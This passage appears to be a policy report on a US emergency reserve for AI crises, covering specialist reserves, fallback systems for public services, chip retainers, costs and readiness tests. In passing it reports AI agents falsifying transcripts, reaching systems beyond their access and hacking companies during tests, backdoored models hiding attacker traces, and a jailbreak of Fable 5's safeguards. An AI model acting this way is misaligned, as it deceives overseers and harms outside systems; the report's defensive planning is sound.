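The two proposals share a legal status but have different purposes. The AI Reserve Corps would exist for emergencies and serve every agency. The Tech Force Reserve would mainly help the Defense Department use AI, and Mahmood's plan does not include joint crisis exercises or job protection. The Tech Force Reserve's practical advantage is that OPM already has a recruitment system and a list of interested people. It would make sense to recruit through the Tech Force and train a small part of the intake for emergencies.

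In late 2026 House Republicans introduced the BRIDGE AI Act. It would have the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects civilian networks, test a programme to bring in AI specialists, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. They would come from national laboratories, federally funded research centres, universities and companies. Including companies would fill the largest gap in the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which does not cover them. There is a precedent in the Defense Department, which has had a similar exchange with private employers since Congress approved it in the defence act for 2017.

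The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), and any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. A companion bill, the ROOT CAUSE Act, may have a better chance of revival because a Democrat, Ritchie Torres, co-sponsors it. It would create a board at CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including those involving AI. The board would need many of the same specialists as a reserve, so Congress would do well to plan the two together.

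### Working cyber reserves

Governments already have reserves for ordinary cyberattacks, and these show some of the choices that an AI reserve would face.

The European Union's Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created an EU Cybersecurity Reserve of private incident-response firms that member states can ask for help in a large attack. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has €36 million to run it over three years. That is about €440,000 a year for each of the 27 members, which would not pay for many weeks of a large response. If governments do not need the hours they have paid for, they can use them for tests and training. An AI reserve should do the same, because tests and training keep the experts familiar with the systems they may have to rescue.

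Michigan founded its volunteer Cyber Civilian Corps in 2013, but the corps could act only after the governor had declared an emergency, which few attacks on a town or a school district would justify. A 2017 law protected the volunteers from lawsuits and let them help local governments, schools, non-profits and operators of critical infrastructure without a declaration. An AI reserve could repeat Michigan's mistake by requiring a presidential declaration. The Hugging Face attack lasted about two days, and it would probably have ended before the government decided whether it was an emergency.

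Estonia has a cyber unit in its Defence League, a national force of part-time volunteers. The unit grew out of the 2007 cyberattacks on Estonian government sites, banks and news outlets. Its members keep their civilian jobs and train together, so they already know one another when an attack begins. Training together is easier in a country of 1.3 million people than in the United States, where experts may live 4,000 kilometres apart.

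The number of people listed in such a reserve is a poor measure of its value. A planner who wants to copy one should ask how often its members have been asked to help, how many came and how long they took.

### Counting the same person twice

An AI reserve, like the medical reserves of 2020, would probably draw on people whose regular employers need them in the same emergency. Many military reserve doctors and nurses worked in civilian hospitals, so a planner who added the reserve's staff to the hospitals' staff would count some people twice. In March 2020 Defense Secretary Mark Esper warned that calling them up would take them away from communities that needed them. Sending a nurse from a quiet city to an overwhelmed one can save lives, but the country gains little when the virus is spreading in both.

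The same thing happened to AI companies in July 2026, though nobody was calling up a reserve. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during security tests. Both companies employ many of the experts a reserve would recruit, and both presumably needed them in-house for at least part of that month.

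Suppose a reserve has 200 members, with 24 from each of five AI companies and 80 from universities, research centres and non-profits. An incident at one company would make its 24 members unavailable, because they would be busy and have a conflict of interest, leaving 176. A new method of stealing model weights could lead all five companies to keep their people, leaving 80. If a quarter of those lacked the necessary clearance, the reserve could send 60 people.

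Military reservists' experience suggests asking employers for a firm promise. If each company agreed to release at least six of its 24 members even during its own emergency, the four companies not under investigation would add 24 people, bringing the total to 84. The promise should be in writing, since LawAI found that employers that lend experts may break an agreement when those experts are most valuable to them.

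A company whose model caused the crisis may be too willing to lend people, because a place in the official response could limit the damage to its reputation. The programme office should not accept those people as investigators, however good they are, but they can still answer questions about the model as witnesses.

Several reserves can also count the same expert. Suppose three agencies each list 50 experts, of whom 30 are on every list and 20 are on that list alone. The government then has 90 experts, not 150. A single register would reveal the overlap, as it would for GPUs. Agencies have no such register, and LawAI's interviewees knew of no complete database even of the AI experts with security clearances who already work in government.

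The most useful recruits may therefore be people whom no company will need during a crisis, such as retired engineers and academics, although universities do not always release their staff willingly. Federally funded research centres may be the easiest source, since many of their staff already have clearances. None of these groups knows the newest models as well as the people who build them. A sensible reserve would still rely on them for the first days and use company employees if they were available.

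### How far AI agents could replace responders

In 2026 AI agents can do some of this work, which reduces the number of people a reserve needs. Hugging Face used an AI model in a real emergency, to reconstruct the July attack. ExecutiveGov reports that in May Anthropic showed members of a House committee how its Mythos model finds flaws in software, but a demonstration by the seller is weak evidence of how a model performs in an emergency.

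In the earlier cyberattack example, a company needed 19 analysts to read 20,000 logged events in 18 hours. Suppose an AI model reads them all and marks 400 as suspicious, and people spend 15 minutes on each, or 100 hours in total. They also need to check the events the model dismissed. If it was wrong about 1% of those, a random sample of 300 has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of containing none of the mistakes. Reading the sample takes another five hours. The total is 105 hours of work, which six people can finish in the same 18 hours.

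The six are still essential, and they must be able to tell when the model is wrong. A reserve of people who can only pass on a model's conclusions adds little beyond the model itself.

There are also times when responders should not trust an agent at all:

- **The model itself is under suspicion.** A backdoored model could overlook the attacker's traces, and a related model from the same developer might share the fault.
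- **The agent could change the evidence.** OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts, so an agent should read a copy of the logs and have no way to alter the original.
- **The agent could reach other systems.** OpenAI's agents did so in July, and Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's models could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner. An exhausted response team could make the same kind of mistake.
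- **The decision belongs to an official.** Someone has to answer for switching off a hospital's software. Contractors may not make the government's decisions, and it would be strange to give an agent more authority than a contractor.

The AI INSIGHT Act, another of the House Republicans' bills, sets reasonable conditions for using AI agents on federal civilian networks. An agency should be able to see which agents it has, limit each one to the access it needs, monitor what it does and shut it off. These conditions are harder to meet during an emergency, when responders are tempted to give an agent wide access to save time, so the limits should be in place before anyone needs the agent.

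Agents are also likely to create work for people. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse to coordinate the response to security flaws that AI finds. If models find flaws faster than engineers can check and repair them, the shortage will shift from people who find flaws to people who decide which to fix first.

Reservists should practise with models from at least two developers, and once a year they should run an exercise without any AI model. This exercise will be slow and probably embarrassing, but the programme office will learn how many people it needs when it cannot trust AI agents.

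## Preparing fallback systems for when AI services cannot be trusted

While specialists work out what is wrong with an AI model, the hospitals and offices that use it must still treat patients and process applications, so they need a fallback system until the model is safe to use again. The American Security Project counts more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI in the US public sector, meaning those where a model's output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect citizens or national security.

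### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of security partners. Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company had about 90 minutes to comply, but Anthropic's two statements on the suspension don't give that figure.

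According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the reason was that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that weaker models, including its own Opus 4.8, found the same flaws in its tests, though the company had an obvious interest in that result. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July, about 18 days after it became unavailable.

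*100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reported that roughly 100 cybersecurity leaders had called on the government to reverse the ban. The head of one Indian security company told NDTV that teams had lost access overnight "with no warning and no recourse". But the public had been able to use Fable 5 for only three days, and Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence* notes that Indian developers had only recently begun to experiment with it. Hardly anyone could have rebuilt a critical service around it in that time. The suspension therefore shows how fast a model can disappear, but it is weak evidence of the harm this would do after a year of use.

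Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout, so a customer could go back to an older one. Federal agencies could not have done this in February, when the government blocked every version of Claude.

### Five kinds of fallback

The table lists the choices roughly in order of how much performance the user loses.

| Fallback | Survives | May fail together with the original because of |
|---|---|---|
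| An earlier version of the same model | A faulty update, an order against the newest model only | A ban on the developer, an outage at its cloud provider, a backdoor that was already in the earlier version |
| Another developer's model | The loss of one developer, a backdoor in one model | A shared cloud provider, an order that covers both companies, a rush of new customers |
| A model on the user's own machines | The loss of the internet, withdrawal by the developer | A fire or power cut in the building, a backdoor in the downloaded weights |
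| Conventional software | Faults in AI models of any kind | Loss of the network, power or database |
| Manual work | The loss of all computers, if staff have paper records | Missing records, too few staff, forgotten skills |

The order can change with the task. If a benefit has simple written rules, ordinary software may calculate it better than any AI model. Moving down the table doesn't always add protection. A model in a hospital's basement would keep running after a government order, but a flood there would stop it and leave a cloud service working. Keeping all five ready would cost too much for most services, so a planner should pick two with different weaknesses. Another developer's model and manual work are a sensible pair for many offices.

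European users have to consider a model developer's country as well as the company itself. Dagens' *Europe’s AI dream hits a US roadblock* reports that public authorities in Europe had already used the suspended models, and that a hospital or municipality could not easily replace an advanced model overnight. A Danish municipality that switches from one American developer to another would still be exposed to another order from Washington. Running an open-weight model on computers in Denmark would avoid this, provided the municipality owned the machines or had reserved capacity on them.

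### Ten days without AI at a benefits office

Suppose a benefits office receives 60 applications an hour, eight hours a day. An AI model sorts them by urgency and summarises the documents, and ten caseworkers decide them. With the model they keep up, and at full stretch they can finish 66 an hour. Without it each caseworker finishes 2.5 an hour, or 25 for the whole office. The backlog is:

backlog = (applications arriving per hour − applications finished per hour) × working hours

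If an office receives 60 applications an hour and staff can process only 25 by hand, the backlog after ten eight-hour days is (60 − 25) × 80 = 2,800 applications. Once the model is back in service, the office can clear only six more an hour than it receives, or 48 a day, so catching up takes about another 58 working days. These rates are assumptions, and an office should replace them with its own measurements.

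| Fallback | Finished per hour | Backlog after ten days | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 57 | 240 | 5 |
| Another developer's model | 54 | 480 | 10 |
| Model on own machines | 45 | 1,200 | 25 |
| Conventional software | 35 | 2,000 | 42 |
| Manual work | 25 | 2,800 | 58 |

These figures are for a fallback that starts at once. If the office needs three days to sign a contract with another developer and adapt its software, it works by hand in the meantime. Its backlog is then 840 from the first three days plus 336 from the other seven, a total of 1,176. That is about the same as if it had used the slower model on its own machines from the start.

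Some applicants can't wait as long as the average delay. Suppose 5% of applicants, or 24 a day, have no money for food. Screening each new application for two minutes takes 16 hours a day, the full time of two caseworkers. The other eight can finish 160 applications a day, starting with the urgent ones. The backlog grows to 3,200 instead of 2,800, but nobody in urgent need joins it. The office should make this choice beforehand and write a one-page list of what counts as urgent.

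The office would need 24 caseworkers to keep up by hand, 14 more than it has. It might once have employed that many. According to Dagens, the Danish government expects AI to free at least 50 million working hours in the public sector by 2035, equal to about 30,000 full-time jobs. If ministries cut those posts, the emergency plan will still include manual work, but the people to do it will be gone. Keeping a list of former caseworkers who could return for two weeks would cost less than keeping the posts.

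### Four conditions and the fire in Daejeon

A fallback must be independent of whatever stopped the original. It also needs enough capacity for full demand, current data, and staff who regularly practise using it. South Korea's government lacked all four for many of its services when a fire broke out in its main data centre in Daejeon on 26 September 2025. The effects resemble what would happen if many offices lost a shared AI service on the same day, although the fire had nothing to do with AI.

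Unlicensed subcontractors were replacing batteries without switching off the power to the rack, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). The government needed 95 days to restore all its services after the fire. State auditors put the damage at 351.1 billion won (about $261 million), almost six times the data centre's own estimate.

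The backups were not independent of the originals. Of 690 backup facilities, 237 were in the same room as the originals, and some data burned along with its copy, according to 김's *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*, a Korean news report on the audit. Only 54 of the centre's 709 systems had disaster recovery systems, and staff used seven of these in the recovery. The Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* (2025) reports that none of the 96 systems destroyed in the fire had a standby server that could take over.

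Estonia keeps copies of essential government data in Luxembourg, in a data centre with legal protection similar to an embassy's. A fire in Tallinn, or even an invasion, would not destroy the copies. But Estonia would still need working software, computers and staff to run services from the copies.

**Current data** was lost when the fire destroyed the G-Drive, the online storage where about 191,000 Korean civil servants kept their work files, because no outside copy existed. Officials said the drive was too large and too slow to back up elsewhere, but its size is a poor excuse. The Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost* puts it at 858 terabytes, which would take about eight days to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and later backups would need to copy only the changes. If the storage was too slow for that, it should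 not have held the only copy of anyone's work.

The government also lacked the capacity to restore everything quickly, so the order of repairs mattered. By 12 October it had restored 260 of the 709 affected systems, including 30 of the 40 most essential, according to Sakshi Post's *South Korea* report that day. The auditors later found that 12 of 58 top-priority systems took at least three weeks to restore. The government had also needed about two weeks to establish that the fire had affected 709 systems, not 647. An office that uses AI could similarly miscount the affected services if it has no list of which ones depend on each model.

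Manual work filled some of the gaps. According to Sakshi Post's *South Korea* report of 29 September, one ministry had to use written approvals to book flights for trade negotiators, people filed complaints in person, and families had to contact individual crematoriums.

South Korea's disease control agency improvised well while its automated reporting system was down, until 28 October. Doctors reported the most dangerous diseases to an existing telephone hotline, and within 24 hours the agency had online forms ready for the others. The forms asked only for essential facts and ran on a commercial service outside the government's data centre. For the diseases that officials later compared, the forms had recorded 3,913 cases, about 95% of the 4,098 in the restored system. The figure was lower for hepatitis C, at 87%, probably because laboratories confirmed some cases later. The agency could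 do this because it already had a hotline, trained staff and a legal duty for doctors to report, so it had to replace only the software.

### Practice, and the loss of unaided skill

The Daejeon centre wrote an emergency manual on battery fires in October 2024, but nobody distributed it to staff. It stayed on one official's computer, 김 reports. Fire drills lasted about ten minutes and did not cover battery fires.

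South Korea's government has sorted about 15,000 public systems into four classes by their effect on people's lives, where it used to sort them mainly by number of users. The top class must be restored within an hour, the second within 3 to 12 hours, the third within one to five days and the last within three weeks. The government's plan of October 2026 requires staff to practise with the real backup systems. According to 김's *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화*, they must switch the top two classes to their backups once a year and run the third class's backups at least once every three years.

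Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems* reported that only 76 systems are in the top class and will get a full duplicate in another data centre. Duplicating only about 0.5% of all systems seems a reasonable way to limit the cost. But some of the duplicates will not be ready until 2030, so one-hour recovery will not be assured for part of the top class until then.

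Practice matters more with AI than with a data centre, because people who use AI every day may lose the skills they need to work without it. In a 2025 study, researchers in Poland compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their clinics began using it to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors found precancerous growths in a smaller share of patients in the later unaided examinations.

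Critics point out that the study was observational. The researchers did not assign doctors at random to use AI, and the clinics were also doing more examinations by then, so a heavier workload could explain some of the fall. A randomised trial in which one group of doctors kept working without AI would give stronger evidence. Still, regular unaided practice takes little time and produces useful information even if the skill loss turns out to be small. The benefits office could work without AI for one afternoon a month. These sessions would soon show whether its caseworkers really finish 2.5 applications an hour, and new staff would get to handle a case by hand before an emergency required it.

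A manual fallback can work when operators know their equipment. In November 2023, Iran-linked hackers broke into a controller at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced the system into manual operation, according to American Security Project. A larger utility whose operators have only supervised an AI system might find manual operation much harder.

### Keeping verified copies

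Planners disagree about how to copy data. At another government data centre, in Daegu, three cloud companies chose to send live copies to a distant site instead of storing tapes offline. According to ZDNet Korea's *국정자원 "백업 포기 사실무근"…'실시간 무중단' 안전성 강화*, the companies reasoned that staff usually carry tapes away only once a month, so a disaster could wipe out a month of data, and that using both methods would be wasteful. For the benefits office, a month of data would be about 10,000 applications.

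That is a good argument if the danger is fire. It is a bad one if the danger is an attacker or a faulty AI agent, because a live copy repeats every deletion and false entry within moments. An office that lets AI agents change its records therefore needs a live copy for fires and an offline one for tampering. A workable procedure for the offline copy is:

1. Save the case records together with the instructions given to the model, the software that connects it to them, and a set of test cases. Save the model's weights too, if the office has them.
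2. Calculate a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Write the hashes down somewhere that the office's AI agents and ordinary accounts cannot reach.
3. Disconnect the copy and keep it in another building.
4. Every three months, load it onto a clean machine, compare the hashes and run the test cases.

A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the copy since the office made it, but not that the data was sound at the time. The office should therefore keep copies from several dates. As with logs, the oldest copy should predate any breach that could still be hidden. In the Medicare case, the breach stayed hidden for 54 days.

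A customer usually can't copy a model that runs on the developer's computers, but it can save everything else on the list and build its software so that another model can replace the first. An Indian technology executive quoted by NDTV recommends this, along with mapping which business processes depend on which model.

### Separate communications

Staff need a way to reach each other that doesn't run on the failed system. The Korean fire took down the government's intranet, and a notice at the entrance of the Government Seoul Office said that people could not enter with their mobile passes. A plan stored on that intranet would have been of little use during the outage.

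At a minimum, an office needs a printed list of telephone numbers and a second messaging service whose accounts don't use its normal login. The list should include the supplier, the neighbouring offices and whoever has the keys. An attacker or a rogue agent that can read the office's email can also read its plans for the response, so staff should move to the second service as soon as they suspect their email is compromised. AI can imitate voices convincingly, so anyone told by telephone to shut something down should call back on the printed number.

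### When to switch back

A model may work differently when it returns to service. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter, which Anthropic admits blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. BridgeMind, a group that tests AI models, said its debugging score for Fable 5 had fallen from 86.2 to 25.9, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'*. Nobody has independently verified that result, and such a large drop may reflect the filter as much as the model, but the cause hardly matters to a user whose requests keep triggering the filter.

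The benefits office could use this rule:

1. Somebody other than the supplier confirms that the cause is known and fixed. After a legal suspension, proof that the order has ended is enough.
2. The model sorts 200 old applications whose correct urgency the office already knows. If it used to get 95% right, the office could require at least 180 correct answers. A model that had dropped to 85% would pass only about 3% of the time, and an unchanged one would almost never fail.
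3. For a week, the model runs alongside the fallback. Staff compare the two but act only on the fallback.
4. The office gives the model a tenth of the applications, then half, then all of them, and keeps the fallback ready for another month.

A named manager who is not responsible for the backlog should approve each step. With 2,800 applications waiting, the person responsible for the backlog would be under the same kind of pressure as the CDC scientist who shipped a faulty test kit. If the model was under suspicion, the office should also recheck a sample of the decisions it made before the shutdown, starting with refusals.

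Finally, somebody has to enter the paper records. Korean health centres had three weeks after their system returned to add the official reports from the outage. The benefits office would have finished 2,000 applications by hand in ten days. At five minutes each, typing them in would take 167 hours, or about two days for all ten caseworkers, on top of the 58 days the office needs to clear the backlog.

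## Sizing, paying for and testing an AI reserve

Once planners know what an AI crisis would use up, they need to decide how much of each resource to hold, set a yearly budget and test the reserve. Suppose, as an illustration rather than a forecast, that researchers find a backdoor in a widely used AI model and the response lasts 60 days. Responders would need 10,000 AI chips throughout, 80 specialists, two diagnostic tools, and fallback systems for 40 public services.

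The number of chips has some basis in experience, but the other quantities are assumptions. Ten thousand chips for 60 days is 600,000 chip-days, slightly less than OpenAI's review of its agents would use in 90 days.

### The inventory

| Item | Quantity | Activation time | Useful life | Yearly cost | Readiness test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial chips on retainer | 12,500 | 12 hours | One-year contracts, chip type reviewed at renewal | $64.8 million | The responders' own program runs on 10,000 chips |
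| Isolated chips | 500 | 1 hour | 4–6 years | $10.3 million | A suspect model runs with no route to the internet |
| Specialists | 200 | 24 hours | A fifth replaced each year | $2.3 million | Reservists log in with working access |
| Diagnostic tools | 2, built separately | 1 hour | Months, rechecked after each major model release | $5 million | Both find planted actions in old attack logs |
| Fallback systems | 40 services | 4 hours | Until the service changes | $10 million | Staff restore a live service |
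| Office, software platform and test runs | 1 | Always open | Continuous | $6.9 million | Staff answer an activation order at night |
| Total | | | | $99.3 million | |

The activation times are targets. The reserve holds more chips than responders need so that losing one of its five suppliers, which have 2,500 each, to an investigation would still leave 10,000. It includes 200 specialists because an industry-wide AI emergency could leave only about 84 available.

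### What the chips would cost

10,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 14.4 million chip-hours

The price depends on the chip and on how firmly the provider promises it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*, the price list for guaranteed short reservations from Amazon's cloud division, gave $5.191 an hour for an Nvidia H100 in its American regions in August 2026. By October the rate was $5.970, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), which the company has since updated. At that rate:

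14.4 million × $5.97 ≈ $86 million

Other prices give very different totals. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* puts the median posted price for chips released between 2020 and 2023 at $1.60 an hour in November 2026, which would bring the bill down to $23 million. But that group includes chips weaker than the H100, and a provider that posts a price may not have 10,000 chips free. AWS charged $12.355 an hour for the newer B200, or $178 million for the same number of chip-hours, though responders would need fewer of the faster chips. AWS charged about 4% more on its cloud for government customers.

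A planner could not count on buying chips on the day instead of paying a retainer. AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML* limits an organisation to reserving 256 machines for any one date. At eight chips each, that is 2,048 chips, about a fifth of the number needed. Some reservations can start within 30 minutes, but only if AWS has chips available, and in early 2026 the whole market was short. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reported that on-demand chips had sold out, and that half the providers SemiAnalysis asked for just 64 H100s or H200s had none. SemiAnalysis sells market data and arranges some rentals, so it may exaggerate the shortage a little, but AWS's rising prices also suggest that chips were scarce.

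The retainer uses the earlier estimate that customers would accept interruptions for a 20% discount on about $71 per chip per day:

12,500 chips × 365 days × $71 × 20% ≈ $64.8 million a year

A fixed price for emergency use would protect the reserve from price rises like AWS's. AWS charged $3.93 an hour for an H100 in March 2025, and the rate rose by about half over the next 19 months. ITPro's *AWS just quietly increased EC2 Capacity Block prices* describes one increase in early 2026, when AWS raised its rates for another type of machine by 15% in most regions. If the contract held emergency use at $71 a day, the 60 days would cost $43 million instead of $86 million.

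SemiAnalysis put the price of a one-year H100 contract at $2.35 per chip per hour in March 2026. At that rate, the 500 isolated chips would cost $10.3 million a year. The total would probably be higher, because the government would also have to pay for a secure site. The chips may stay useful longer than planners once feared, since SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the prices they had agreed two or three years earlier.

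### What the people, tools and fallbacks would cost

If 200 reservists train twice a year, as LawAI suggests, for five days each time, their yearly cost is:

- Pay: 200 people × 10 days × $627 = $1.25 million
- Travel, at an assumed $2,000 a trip: 200 × 2 × $2,000 = $0.8 million
- Clearances for the 40 people who join each year: 40 × $5,890 = $0.24 million
- Continuous vetting, which checks cleared people for new problems: 200 × $83.40 = $0.02 million

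The last two prices come from DCSA (2025), the price list of the Defense Department agency that carries out most federal background investigations. Its standard charge to civilian agencies for a Top Secret clearance investigation is $5,890, so clearing the first 200 members would cost about $1.2 million. Priority service costs $471 more per person, which is probably worth it for an agency in a hurry, though the price list doesn't include a guaranteed time saving.

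The remaining figures are mostly guesses. Two teams of five engineers, who could maintain the diagnostic tools, would cost $5 million a year at $500,000 per engineer. Each fallback gets $250,000 a year for a second model, staff practice and offline copies. The office and the platform cost $2 million each, as in the plan for a national computing reserve. Two one-day activations of 10,000 chips add $2.9 million.

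The commercial chips make up about two-thirds of the total cost and the reservists about 2%. Doubling the reservist corps would cost $2.3 million a year, while a 10% cut in the chip retainer would save $6.5 million, so a planner short of money should look for savings in the retainer first.

Using the reserve would cost extra. Paying 80 specialists for the 43 working days in a 60-day response would cost $2.2 million, bringing the cost of the response to about $88 million with chips at the October price. Including ten days of training, these reservists would serve 53 days in the year, well under the 130-day limit.

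### When the reserve is worth its cost

The reserve is worth holding if

yearly cost < yearly chance of a crisis × loss the reserve would prevent

The loss prevented should be counted net of the cost of the response. No reliable estimate of it exists. Suppose a severe crisis would do $20 billion of damage and the reserve would prevent a tenth of that, or $2 billion. The reserve would then break even if the chance of such a crisis were about 5% a year ($99.3 million ÷ $2 billion). The table shows the expected yearly saving under other assumptions.

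| Yearly chance of a crisis | Prevents $0.5 billion | Prevents $2 billion | Prevents $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $5 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| 3% | $15 million | $60 million | $300 million |
| 10% | $50 million | $200 million | $1 billion |

If the reserve prevents $2 billion of damage, it is worth buying at a probability of 10% but not at 1%. If it prevents only $0.5 billion, it is not worth buying even at 10%. If it prevents $10 billion, it just about pays for itself even at 1%.

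It is better to test the parts of the reserve separately. The commercial chips cost about $70 million a year, including the platform and the test activations. The people, tools, fallbacks and isolated chips together cost about $30 million. If each of these two groups would prevent $1 billion of damage in a crisis, the second is worth having when the annual chance of a crisis is above 3%, but the commercial chips only when it is above 7%. At 5%, the planner should buy everything except the commercial chips, even though the reserve as a whole appears to break even. Splitting the prevented damage evenly is another assumption, and the groups partly depend on each other, since 80 specialists without chips would prevent less damage.

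### If the probabilities are guesses

A sceptic can object that nobody knows whether the yearly chance of an AI crisis is 1% or 10%. The incidents of 2026 show that AI agents can break into outside systems, but none is known to have caused billions of dollars of damage. Both people who want a reserve and people who want to save the money can therefore pick a probability that supports their position.

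The objection is strong against the commercial retainer, which mostly buys the right to interrupt other customers, but much weaker against items that are useful in ordinary times. A hospital can use its fallback during a power cut or a supplier's outage. Security teams can use the diagnostic tools on ordinary break-ins, and CAISI could use the isolated chips every day. If such uses are worth $25 million a year, emergency use has to justify only the other $5 million. The break-even chance then falls from 3% to 0.5%, so the reserve is worth its cost whether the chance of an emergency is 1% or 10%.

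Supporters of almost any project can claim everyday benefits, so the planner should count only uses that somebody would otherwise pay for, not vague promises that agencies will find the machines helpful. If CAISI would rent 300 chips anyway, the planner can subtract what it would have paid for them from the reserve's cost.

### Readiness tests with pass marks

The National Science and Technology Council compared its planned computing reserve to the US Merchant Marine, the civilian ships and sailors that can support the military in a war. The military already tests whether its reserve cargo ships can sail at short notice. In September 2019, US Transportation Command, which moves American forces overseas, activated 33 ships without warning. The Maritime Executive's *Activation Exercise Reveals Challenges Facing U.S. Sealift Fleet* (2019) reported that 27 of them (82%) were ready for sea within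 five days, the fewest that would meet the 80% target.

The result looks much worse for the fleet as a whole. According to Inside Defense, the command considered only 39 of the 61 ships "ready for tasking". Defense News' *The US military ran the largest stress test of its sealift fleet* (2019) put the share fully ready for a major operation at 40.7%. An AI reserve should report results for every chip and person on its list, because a reserve that activates only its best suppliers can pass a test while most of it is unready.

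The size of a test matters too. DVIDS, a US military news service, reports that these ship exercises have run since 1994 and usually involve only a few vessels, and that activating dozens also strains the organisations that maintain and crew them. RAND's *Approaches to Strategic Sealift Readiness* recommends activating several ships together for several days at sea, and including every ship within a set period.

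For the AI reserve, the tests could work as follows:

1. **Commercial chips:** An official sends the order at an hour the suppliers do not know. Within 12 hours the responders' program must be running on 10,000 of the 12,500 chips, and it must still be running 12 hours later. The tester should exempt hospitals and other essential customers from displacement.
2. **Reservists:** The office calls all 200. Within 24 hours, 160 must have logged in on an approved machine and opened a test case file. The mark is twice the number needed because employers will release people more readily for a drill than during their own emergency.
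3. **Diagnostic tools:** The tester gives both tools the logs of an old attack with ten planted actions and some falsified entries. Each tool must find at least nine of the ten within a day.
4. **Fallback systems:** A manager switches off the AI model at a working public service. Within four hours staff must restore the service to at least 75% of its normal output, with every urgent case handled. Ten services a year would cover all 40 in four years.

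These targets are proposals, but they have precedents. The U.S. Navy Reserve aims to be able to mobilise 50,000 sailors in 30 days and to keep 80% of its force ready. It expects each sailor's medical and administrative records to be complete beforehand. For an AI reservist, that would mean a valid clearance, a working access badge, a completed conflict-of-interest check and a written promise from their employer to release them.

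Discussion exercises like the 2024 one on computing cannot show whether a password works, but they are still useful for finding out who would call whom. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends holding them regularly with companies and non-profits.

Someone also has to be accountable for a failed test. The Association of Defense Communities' *Air Force Plans No-Notice Readiness Review* (2026) reports that the US Air Force plans unannounced inspections and will hold unit commanders responsible for failures. The Air Force had just cut its regular readiness reviews from four a year to one. An official who will be blamed for a failure has reason to prefer easy tests, so an outside body should choose the date and mark the results.

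### Protecting the money for upkeep

Upkeep is easy to cut because nothing visibly breaks when an agency postpones a test. Without upkeep, a ventilator stockpile still contains ventilators, but an AI reserve soon loses its suppliers and its passwords expire.

LawAI recommends a dedicated appropriation for the corps. Congress could fund the whole reserve this way, with a separate line for maintenance and tests that the agency may not spend on new equipment. Money that stays available for two or three years would keep the retainers in force when Congress is late with a budget. The office should also budget in chip-hours, so that when prices rise it asks for more money instead of quietly cutting capacity.

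A funding gap would quickly disrupt clearances. DCSA generally cannot start work until the customer agency has set the money aside. It may start work for some existing customers on a letter of intent, but it moves to suspend their services if the money does not arrive within 30 days.

The $88 million for a real response should come from a separate emergency fund. Otherwise an official might delay activation to protect next year's maintenance budget. LawAI notes that disaster or contingency money may be available during a declared emergency, and that agencies could reimburse the corps for the reservists they use. A fund that needs no declaration would be better for the first days.

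The retainers can also protect upkeep. The office could hold back a fifth of each supplier's fee, about $13 million a year across the five companies, until the supplier passes its yearly test. The companies would then have a good reason to press the office to hold the test.

### Who should own the reserve

The strongest argument for a **civilian agency** is that most victims would probably be civilians. Hospitals, city governments and AI companies may be more willing to share logs with a non-military agency, and foreign researchers could help with unclassified work. Egan and colleagues want the government to make CAISI its lead agency for AI risks and fund it properly. But even the $100 million a year in the draft House bill would barely cover this reserve, leaving nothing for the centre's ordinary work. CAISI also has little experience of emergencies.

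**The military** has that experience, along with secure sites and reservists whose jobs the law protects. But the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic could make AI companies reluctant to give the military more control, and in a war the department would be tempted to keep the reserve for itself. The sealift results also show that experience with surprise tests does not guarantee a ready fleet.

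A **shared scheme** could use the strengths of both. The sealift fleet already works this way, with the Navy's Military Sealift Command running some ships and the Transportation Department's Maritime Administration running the others. But each owner may wait for the other to pay or decide, as HHS and FEMA sometimes did in 2020.

A civilian agency should own the reserve, with one budget and one official who can activate it at any hour. The separate approval in the council's plan would be too slow for an attack that lasts two days. The approving body could instead review the official's decision within 48 hours and stop the response if it disagrees. The Defense Department could house the isolated chips and run the surprise tests, since it would have no reason to grade another agency leniently.
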